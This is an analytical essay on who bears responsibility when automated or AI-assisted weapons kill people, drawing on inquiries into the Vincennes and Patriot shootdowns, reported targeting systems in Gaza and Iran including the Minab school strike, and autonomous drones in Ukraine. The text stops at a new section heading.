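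The design of a display can also affect how much control people feel they have. *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* reports that people felt more in control of an automated object when it responded to their actions in a way unrelated to the task, and describes this extra feeling of control as illusory. A weapon's display that flashes or beeps whenever the operator clicks might have a similar effect, so an operator's sincere belief that they were in control is weak evidence that they were.

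### Judging a single decision

An investigator is usually examining one attack, and an average share of responsibility doesn't show how responsible the operator was for it. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore add two measures for a single event in which the operator made the final choice.

The first estimates how much of the relevant information came from the operator. It compares three estimates of the probability that the object is a target: one based only on the machine's output, one based only on what the operator saw, and one that combines both correctly. If *D* is the distance between two estimates, the operator's share of the information is

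*D*(combined, machine) / [*D*(combined, machine) + *D*(combined, operator)].

If the combined estimate is the same as the machine's, the operator's observation changed nothing and the share is zero.

The second measure rates how reasonable the operator's action was. It is *e*^(*U* − *U*\*), where *U* is the expected value of the chosen action and *U*\* is the expected value of the best one available. The best action scores 1, and much worse actions score close to zero.

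Douer and Meyer's numerical example can be put in military terms. Suppose a fifth of the objects in an area are threats. The machine flags one object as a threat, which alone would put the probability that it is one at 72 percent. The operator sees strong signs that the object is harmless, which alone would put the probability at 1 percent. Together, the two sources put it at 8 percent. The operator holds fire, but the object turns out to be a threat.

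The operator contributed 79 percent of the information by this measure. Holding fire also scores 1 for reasonableness, because a correct decision of either kind earned 10 points, a wrongful shot lost 10 and a missed threat lost 20. Operators who make this choice will still miss a threat 8 percent of the time, so the bad result does not prove that the decision was bad. An investigator who knew only that the operator had overruled a correct warning might easily conclude that it was.

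The second measure depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. If missing a threat had lost more than 220 points instead of 20, firing would have been the better choice at the same 8 percent. The measure also depends on the scale of those values. In one close case in the paper, the slightly worse action scores 78 percent. Multiplying every value by ten would not change how the outcomes compare, but the same action would then score about 9 percent. An investigator can use the measure to check which action was best, but should not put much weight on the exact score of the other one.

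### Influence and blame

People consider a supervisor's title as well as their influence when assigning blame. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* asked participants who was responsible for a wrongful action by an AI system or robot. Participants considered the supervisor more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, when the system was "supervised" than when it was fully autonomous. A weapon's supervisor could therefore be blamed because of their title even if their measured share of the decision was close to zero.

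*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports a study in which people divided responsibility for crashes between the driver, the car and its manufacturer. They blamed drivers for crashes that the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. Operators of automated weapons may likewise be blamed for the actions of a system they could barely influence.

There is also evidence that people consider conduct when they assign blame. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies in which 628 participants read short stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether person or machine, and greater blame for one reduced the blame for the other. An operator who followed procedure might therefore receive less blame than one who did not, even if both had the same influence over the outcome. But the studies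 tested how members of the public react to stories, and a court would apply its own rules.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger, describes a decision that others influenced but for which he took responsibility. He was twenty hours into a battle in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised the team to fire, but they engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

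The same calculation could apply even though his advisers were mostly people. If he had no independent view of the target, his share of the information was close to zero, and it may well have been reasonable to go along with three sources that agreed, even though he had the authority to refuse.

Ramos thinks AI might have helped that day by pointing out contradictions between the reports. He opposes letting it make the final decision in close ground combat, where a person crouching by a road may be a child at play or someone planting a bomb, because he believes machines lack the judgment to tell which. Douer and Meyer's formula would give a platoon leader in that situation a substantial share if Ramos is right about the machines, but a small one if they turn out to be much better than he expects.

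## Who answered for earlier air-defence accidents?

Ramos told his commander at once that the mistake was his. Blame is harder to assign after an air-defence accident, when many people and several machines contributed to one launch. An American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Official inquiries reconstructed what the crews saw, how long they had to decide and why the missiles were launched.

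### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the USS *Vincennes*, a cruiser with the Aegis air-defence system, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. About seven minutes later, two missiles from the ship hit the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

A person decided to fire on the Iran Air flight. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key, and another crew member pressed a button to authorise the launch. The published version omits the section on how the crew had configured Aegis, so it does not show which mode they were using.

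Rogers learned of a possible air threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he made his decision. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, reviewed the inquiry and thought Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, as the aircraft came within ten nautical miles. Until then, Rogers had mostly been dealing with the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the crew turned hard at 30 knots to aim another, which threw books and loose equipment to the floor of the combat centre.

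Aegis tracked the airliner accurately. The ship's recordings show that the airliner climbed steadily from take-off and that its transponder, which answers identification signals, sent a code of the kind civilian aircraft use. Military aircraft can send that code too, so the code did not prove the aircraft was harmless, but the steady climb was at least a reason to doubt that it was attacking.

The crew came to believe that the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter. Bandar Abbas served both civilian and military aircraft, and an identification supervisor selected the airliner on his console as it left. His separate interrogation device did not follow the airliner automatically, and its range setting stayed on the airport for almost 90 seconds. It probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The supervisor saw a code that US intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s and told the rest of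 the crew that the aircraft was an F-14. One officer jumped up and said that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

In the half-minute before the decision, a sailor reported that the aircraft was descending, although the readout at his own station would have shown it climbing. The air-warfare officer advising Rogers passed this on without checking the readout in front of him. Rogers was following the gunboats on a large screen that could not show altitude.

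Two Navy medical specialists attributed the false reports to stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people distort new information to fit what they already expect. The crew had reasons to expect an attack, since intelligence reports had warned of one around the 4 July holiday and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. The airliner left 27 minutes late and did not answer the ship's radio warnings. Its pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the emergency frequency, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. Experience may also have misled the crew. In the month before the accident, only two of the 150 challenges that US ships in the region issued to aircraft went to commercial flights.

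Aegis had not recommended the wrong target, so this was not automation bias in the usual sense. The inquiry concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's computers. The captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged that it was not a threat, partly because of how far from his ship it would pass.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, found no negligence or culpable conduct by any American and recommended no discipline. Crist agreed that Rogers had made the correct decision on the facts he had, but issued a non-punitive letter of censure to the air-warfare officer for failing to check the altitude. Crist thought that officer's last report "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the report had been decisive. He also argued that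 such a letter is meant as private advice, and that it could hardly be private after so much publicity. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci sided with Crowe and had the letter withdrawn. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that no officer or sailor would face disciplinary action.

Crowe held Iran mainly responsible because its gunboats had started the fight and it had let an airliner fly into it. Iran's conduct may have been reckless, but it does not explain why several sailors thought a climbing aircraft was descending. Crowe had also repeated their mistake in public when he first announced that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty found that it had been slower, climbing and inside the corridor.

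Before the report came out, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* described leaked findings that the crew, not Aegis, was at fault. Crowe likewise concluded that Aegis had performed as designed, and pointed out that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify an aircraft's type. But both he and Fogarty recommended changes to the displays, including a way to show altitude on the large screens. Without it, the captain depended on other people to tell him the altitude, so the design contributed to the deaths even though no part of the system broke.

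The United States compensated the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655 *ex gratia*, meaning without admitting legal liability. It reached a settlement with Iran in 1996, according to doc.surf's *Iran Air Flight 655*, a copy of an encyclopedia article. The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents, puts the payment at $61.8 million, or about $213,000 for each person who died.

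### The British Tornado

Patriot is the US Army's ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In its semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each engagement, while in its automatic mode the operator can only veto engagements. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how the Army came to rely on the automatic mode.

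On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew on the ground were watching for ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification signal to the object and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They launched, and the Tornado's pilot and navigator died instantly.

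Patriot's software classified missiles mainly by their flight path. The Army had programmed it with very broad criteria that covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met those criteria when it began its descent. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The identification signal failed because the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply. The cockpit instruments may not have shown the fault, and the crew, who had checked their switches, did not know that anything was wrong. A reply to the encrypted signal would have prevented the engagement. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.

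The battery was also isolated because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly. It described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that the battery lacked its own link to headquarters, not that the missile launched without a person involved.

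The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats, with little attention to false alarms. The board found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. This is better evidence for a deliberate pause than the driver studies behind the five-second proposal, because it comes from a real engagement. But the board's summary gives no estimate of how long the crew would have had to wait, and a real anti-radiation missile might have hit them while they waited.

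British and American officials described the cause differently. US Central Command concluded that the battery's crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Its officials attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder. In Parliament, the British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) also said that the battery had followed its rules of engagement, but that no single cause was to blame.

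The British board listed eight contributory factors. Several were decisions that other people had made well before the Tornado took off, such as the rules of engagement and the classification criteria. Planners had also laid out the return route without considering where the Patriot batteries were. If the Patriot crew followed the rules, that is a good reason not to punish them, but it doesn't settle whether the people who wrote the rules should have foreseen the danger. The summary recommends changes to equipment and procedures and does not blame anyone.

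### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted to keep using Patriot's automatic mode but check targets again before firing. They ordered batteries to leave their launchers on standby. The software could still process a target automatically, but no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

Eleven days after the first accident, Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died while returning to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* (NBC News, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*). Two batteries had reported an incoming Iraqi missile to their command centre.

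According to Hawley, the missile track was false, and investigators later attributed it to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The battalion's tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

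According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, based on Central Command's summary, however, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The difference matters for blame because an officer who orders a launch at a false target is mistaken about the target, while one who means only to prepare for a launch is mistaken about the weapon. Training in target identification might prevent the first mistake but would do little about the second.

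An Army board recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for not aborting the Patriot missile after launch, which operators can do. Hawley thought this unwarranted. He accused the board of hindsight bias and argued that the crews in both accidents had done what the Army trained them to do. A Central Command spokeswoman said that "no disciplinary action was warranted", according to the report in the AI Incident Database. Her statement does not necessarily conflict with the board's recommendation, because the reprimand may never have been issued.

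The standby order was meant to slow the system down, much like the delays that reformers now propose. It created a pause, but the command that ended the pause also released the missile, so there was no separate decision to fire. It would have been safer to require one command to prepare the launcher and another to launch.

### Why the crews trusted Patriot

Hawley explains that the Army had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where objects are harder to tell apart. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews had to engage Iraqi ballistic missiles, a process too fast and complex for people to control step by step. The Army was pleased with the results and came to rely on the automatic mode, despite anecdotal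 reports that it had nearly caused attacks on friendly aircraft.

Hawley says that in 1992 he urged the developers of the system and its training to be cautious, but he "got nowhere". After the 2003 accidents, a general asked how the Army could keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that the Army had trusted the automation naively and had not prepared its crews to supervise it. He is partly defending his own earlier advice, so his account of how others received it deserves some caution.

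A separate review by the Defense Science Board (2005) supports much of his diagnosis. The board described Patriot's operating procedures as largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. But in the 30-day campaign, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. The board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

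Patriot shot down only two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in all, so almost a fifth of them were against friendly aircraft. A crew that had learned only how well the system worked against missiles would have had no reason to expect such a high proportion.

The Defense Science Board also found that the encrypted identification system had "performed very poorly". The same weakness had appeared in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It wanted operators to have more oversight and control of Patriot's main actions, but cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the accidents.

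If responsibility depends on what people could have known and prevented, the officials who left this defect unrepaired despite years of warning had a weaker excuse than the crew that shot down the Tornado with only a minute to decide. Yet the reprimand the Army board recommended after the F/A-18's loss was for a tactical director who worked under the same time pressure as the crews.

### The Oerlikon gun in South Africa

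In 2007, a South African Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers during an exercise. Early reports attributed the accident to a suspected software fault, but this does not establish whether a computer was controlling the gun when it fired.

Who might be responsible depends on what caused the accident. If software moved the gun or fired it without a command, investigators would look at the manufacturer and whoever tested the program. If a mechanical part broke while soldiers were operating the gun by hand, they would look at maintenance, and the accident would have little to do with autonomous weapons. In either case, they would also have to ask why soldiers were within the gun's reach. The early reports establish none of this, so the accident is poor evidence about what happens when people delegate authority to a machine.

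### Human approval and operating mode

The aircraft shootdowns allow a firmer comparison:

| | Iran Air 655 | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating mode | A person had to turn a firing key | The crew launched, under largely automatic procedures | Automatic, with launchers on standby |
| Time to decide | 3 minutes 40 seconds, mostly spent on another fight | About a minute | Little, since the staff had to act quickly |
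| What the machine showed | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | An anti-radiation missile | A ballistic missile |
| What people did | Reported a descending F-14 and fired | Trusted the classification and fired | Readied the launchers, perhaps without meaning to fire |
| Treatment of those involved | Letter of censure withdrawn, no discipline | Central Command found that the crew had followed the rules | Reprimand recommended, but Central Command saw no need for discipline |

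Human approval did not prevent any of these errors. Rogers approved a launch based on false reports from his own crew, although the ship's computers held the correct data. In the Tornado case, the machine was wrong, and the crew that fired had little independent information with which to correct it. In the F/A-18 case, the step meant to give people a second look triggered the launch.

Inquiries may understate the value of human approval because they examine the cases in which people failed to stop an attack. A crew that refuses to fire at a friendly aircraft may leave nothing to investigate. Rogers held fire when the airliner was 20 nautical miles away, although his air-warfare officer had asked to engage. That gave the crew about another minute and a half to discover their mistake, but they did not use the time to check the altitude.

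Wesley and Poynton, in their Small Wars Journal article, cite the Patriot deaths as a reason for rigorous testing, redundant information and accountable commanders, but deny that the deaths prove a person must always perform the final act. The *Vincennes* supports them on that point, because a person did perform the final act there. But their argument does not remove the need for the extra operator control that the Defense Science Board recommended. A Patriot crew with a working link to headquarters and training in false alarms could have done much more than perform the final act.

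The operating mode did not predict who was held responsible either. Captain Rogers turned the key himself, yet his superiors defended his decision, while an Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director supervising launchers that fired automatically. Three shootdowns are too few to show a pattern, and the US military was judging its own people in all of them. Its reviewers seem to have cared more about whether a person had followed the rules and reasonably believed in the threat than about the operating mode. By that standard, Rogers could rely on what his officers told him, while the officer who told him the aircraft was descending received a censure, which Carlucci later had withdrawn.

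## Who answers for AI-assisted strikes and autonomous drones in recent wars?

The US Department of Defense published most of its inquiry into the *Vincennes* in the year of the shootdown, so anyone can check what the crew saw and when. Less is public about more recent cases. Outsiders' knowledge of AI in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine comes largely from anonymous officers, leaks from an unpublished investigation, a drone maker's account of his own product, and wreckage.

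### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, software that the Israeli army reportedly used to pick out suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Six Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, told the reporter Yuval Abraham that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war in Gaza, and that the army let officers adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. They said officers spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the person was a man. They also said the army had checked several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was wrong about 10 percent of the time.

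One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could have approved all 37,000 in 26 eight-hour days. If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of those people had no real link to an armed group. The rate does not include civilians killed because they were near a man Lavender had identified correctly.

The officers were in the loop because they had to approve each target, but checking a target's sex catches only one kind of mistake. Abraham's sources described others, such as marking a man who had the same name as a militant or used a phone that a militant once owned. An officer who checks only that the target is male will approve both. That officer has no evidence about whether the man is a militant except Lavender's output, so by Douer and Meyer's measure for single decisions, the officer contributes none of the information on that question.

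People higher up had made the more important choices. According to the sources, they set the score at which someone counted as a militant, permitted strikes on men in their family homes, and accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a junior militant. An officer at a screen could still refuse a target and so bears some responsibility, but 20 seconds was seldom enough time to find a reason to refuse.

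The Gospel is a separate system that recommends buildings rather than people as targets. +972 and Local Call reported on it in November 2023, and the Israeli military described it on its own website that month. The military said its goal was for the software's recommendations to match the analysts' identifications completely. Even a complete match would not prove that the analysts were still checking the software's work.

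The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that officers had to assess the expected harm to civilians in each strike. The military was describing its rules, while the officers described what people did under pressure, so both accounts could be partly true. The figures of 20 seconds and 10 percent come from one investigation. The Guardian's report, published the same day, does not independently confirm them because it relied on the same officers' testimony.

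As of December 2026, there was no public sign that anyone had faced trial or discipline over a strike based on Lavender. The International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants in November 2024 for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The court's public summary deals mostly with starvation and the blocking of aid and does not mention targeting software.

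### More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command claimed that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. At that rate, a single reviewer working without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each target.

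No army works that way. If several teams review targets in parallel, and some of the work happens before the war starts, the average is

time per review = (teams × time available) / (targets × reviews per target).

The number of American review teams is not public, but some invented numbers show how much the result depends on it:

| Teams | Time available | Reviews per target | Average time per review |
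|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 hours | 1 | 86 seconds |
| 20 | 24 hours | 1 | 29 minutes |
| 20 | 48 hours | 1 | 58 minutes |
| 20 | 48 hours | 3 | 19 minutes |

The United States had also planned for this war long before it began. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Central Command maintains a list of fixed targets, compiled over decades and scrutinised by military lawyers. People normally look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The figure of 86 seconds therefore measures the pace of the bombing and is a poor estimate of how long anyone spent on a target.

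The reviewers may still have had too little time. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that officials told Bloomberg the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. The administration chose when to start the war and how hard to strike on the first day, so it created much of the time pressure itself.

AI contributed to the pace of the strikes. The military plans strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence. Maven can suggest and rank targets, and it uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets through Maven on the first day. That is close to the number of targets struck, but they may not have been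 the same targets, and Central Command may already have known about the ones Claude suggested. Albergotti's sources say AI is mostly useful for finding unknown or moving targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has maintained that people made the final decisions on what to attack and when.

### The school in Minab

Two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval compound, and the main US targeting database still listed the building as military.

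Satellite images showed that the building's use had changed. Separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017, according to an analysis of the images in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the targeting database. People reviewed the building several times after that without updating its entry, according to The Decoder.

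The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, after the entrances and the play area had appeared. If so, old imagery cannot be the whole explanation. Someone probably either trusted the database label over an image that already showed signs of a school, or never looked closely at the image.

#### What AI contributed

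There is no public evidence that an AI system chose the Minab school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes this while describing AI's role in the wider operation. The building was probably on Central Command's list for years before the war. Albergotti's sources dismiss the early suspicion of AI and blame the people who gathered the intelligence and kept the list.

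The claim that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven, is better supported. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that these personnel had expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, but the investigation's report is not available outside the government. Such automation bias would make AI a contributor to the strike even if no software recommended the building as a target.

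According to Hindustan Times, Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the attack, the company built tools that look for inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, but it does not show that anyone had asked Palantir for one beforehand.

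According to CNN's sources, as summarised in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained repeated alerts to recheck outdated intelligence. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes, and that two sources gave "expediency" as the reason.

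These accounts have different consequences for blame. Staff who expected Maven to warn them and received no warning misunderstood what the software could do, and whoever trained them would share the blame. Commanders who saw a warning and went ahead chose to accept the risk, so they have a much weaker excuse. Both may have happened, since the people relying on Maven need not have been the people who saw the alerts. An investigator would have to find out which warnings reached the officer who approved this target, and whether so many other targets carried the same warning that officers had stopped paying attention to it.

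Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this error, because an internet search could have found the school. That is plausible for software with access to current images and the open web, but software that read only the military's database would have repeated the database's mistake more quickly.

#### The investigation

Within about a week, the military completed the first two stages of its standard damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. In March, it opened a formal investigation that was to include interviews with planners, commanders and those who carried out the strike (Michigan Public, 2026). The preliminary findings contradicted President Trump's attempts to deny American responsibility, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

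A general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted a version of the report in April, which Central Command then kept. Cohen's sources complained that nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts examine all the relevant intelligence. They called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that stage, and attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved many layers of the organisation.

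The people in the chain are not all equally responsible. The analyst who recorded the changes in 2019 seems to have done the job properly. Whoever left two databases unconnected created a risk without knowing where it would cause harm. The commanders who approved the strike had the last chance to check, and if CNN's sources are right, they had also been warned. According to NDTV, the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 makes commanders responsible whatever automated tool they use.

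Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the administration had still not directly accepted blame for the Iran school strike. Trump told Fox News that month that old intelligence or a mistake was possible, but that he did not think there could be a conclusive report. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials said the report had been all but complete for months, while the Pentagon publicly maintained that the investigation was ongoing.

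The difference between "complete" and "ongoing" could matter because a provision in the House of Representatives' defence bill would make the Pentagon hand over the final report within 30 days of completion. As drafted, the provision would not force the Pentagon to release a report it never declares complete.

As of December 2026, the Pentagon was not known to have released the report and had not publicly named anyone it held responsible. Representative Thomas Massie made the most direct attempt to hold a senior official accountable by introducing a resolution to impeach Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. One article of the resolution connects the strike to Hegseth's dismantling of the department's measures to protect civilians, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). The officials Bloomberg cited also listed cuts to civilian-protection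 staff among the causes.

A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of "launching an indiscriminate attack". The mission's report is not binding, though courts might later use it. The mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, so it is hard to dismiss the mission as that government's ally.

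Anzalone (2026), in the Antiwar.com article *UN Report*, writes that the mission found that the United States "intentionally targeted" the school building. This wording can easily mislead, because an attacker can intentionally target a building it believes to be military without knowing that it is a school full of children. The leaked American findings fit that description, in which the missiles hit the intended building but people had misidentified it. Human Rights Watch, in *Iran* (2026), based its criticism on that mistake, arguing that the use of outdated data showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

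#### How many people died

The published death tolls differ considerably:

| Source | Children | All deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan Public, March | Many | At least 165 |
| The Intercept, March | Most of the dead | At least 175 |
| Minab's prosecutor, early April, in DeCamp | 120 pupils | 156 |
| Iranian state media, in Cohen | 168 | 182 |
| Bloomberg, in The Straits Times | At least 123 | More than 150 |

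The prosecutor's count is the most detailed: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a pregnant teacher's unborn child. It is also lower than the figures from March, and an Iranian official had little reason to understate the number. State media's figure for children alone is higher than the prosecutor's total, so at least one of the two must be wrong.

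### Ten drones near Bakhmut

People approved the targets in Iran, but drones in a Ukrainian test reportedly found and killed soldiers without an operator's approval. The Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy described ten drones that lost their communications link and then used onboard AI to identify and attack targets.

His account became public on 10 June 2026, but the test took place earlier. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, an opinion article from November, places it near the eastern city of Bakhmut two years earlier, or about 2024. He says at least two combatants died and that they were probably the first people killed by autonomous drones.

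The story depends on Kokhanovskyy, who makes drones and benefits if people believe they work. Ten drones without a link could not have sent back pictures of what they hit, so evidence of the deaths must have come from elsewhere, perhaps another drone watching the field or soldiers who went there later. Even if Kokhanovskyy is right about the launch, he may not know which drone killed whom, or whether the software recognised a soldier before the drone hit the ground near him.

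The test is consistent with Bondar and Mande's statement that nobody has fielded a drone with true onboard autonomy from start to finish, because a single trial is not regular use. If the account is accurate, the system tested fits the American definition of an autonomous weapon.

Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". By that description, whoever drew the boundary decided who could die. That person needed to know that there were no civilians in the field, and would be the first person to question if there were. The published accounts mention only soldiers among the dead. An enemy may lawfully kill soldiers in war unless they are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. No official investigation of the test is public.

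### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times reported in August that the drone had probably selected its final target autonomously, and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* summarises the evidence.

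According to Ukrainian officers and specialists who examined the wreckage, Russian operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station. On the last stretch, its software was supposed to find a target on its own, most likely a propane tank. The drone failed to get around a neighbouring building and exploded there.

The deaths are well documented. The evidence that no person was steering is good but partly indirect. Investigators found no antennas for remote control on drones of this kind. The Polish newspaper report *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* (Rzeczpospolita) notes that this alone does not prove that a drone chooses its targets, since it could be following a programmed route. Stronger evidence came from an unencrypted computer module, which held images of the terrain and code for the kinds of objects the software had learned to recognise and attack.

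Some of this hardware came from drones other than the one that killed the three civilians in July. The Insider says the modules, Nvidia's Jetson Orin minicomputers, were found in the wreckage of other Russian aircraft, and the New York Times reporters saw two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks. Homeland Security Newswire, however, says the chip was in the July drone. If The Insider's more detailed account is right, the conclusion about the July drone depends on its being the same type as the others. The chip alone is weak evidence, because Ukrainian intelligence also found one in a Russian cruise missile.

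Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Rzeczpospolita reported her as saying it would be the first if the findings were confirmed, and this conditional version seems to fit the evidence better.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes the drone as "fully autonomous". Yet people had chosen the petrol station and the kind of object to attack, and the software only had to find a propane tank there. Under the Pentagon's definitions, the tanks at one station might count as a specific target group selected by an operator, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. A drone that roamed the city looking for any propane tank would clearly be autonomous, even with the same hardware and software.

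Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the three deaths, since the operators had selected a category of target and no particular victim. This may make criminal intent hard to prove. But the drone seems to have killed these people because it could not clear a building, and it could have hit the same wall even if an operator had picked out one tank by hand. Humans decided to send explosives to a petrol station in a city, and they could foresee that people might be nearby.

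The software's developers also had a part in the deaths if, as the recovered code suggests, they trained it to attack propane tanks. Nvidia's connection is more remote. The company confirmed that the photographed module was its product, but denied selling it in Russia and said it cannot track resold devices. The module costs a few hundred dollars and has many civilian uses, so Nvidia knew far less about this use, and could do less to prevent it, than the people who wrote the targeting code.

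As of December 2026, there was no public sign of charges over the attack. Investigators have traced the computer to its manufacturer, but the published accounts do not name the Russians who programmed or launched the drone.

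## Whom does the law hold responsible?

A claim against Russia over the Zaporizhzhia attack would not need to identify the people who launched the drone. Convicting a person is harder because a prosecutor usually has to prove what that person intended or knew.

When an attack kills a civilian, the law may hold the state responsible, or the person who launched the attack, that person's commander, or whoever developed and supplied the weapon. The proof required is different for each.

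### One truck, two systems

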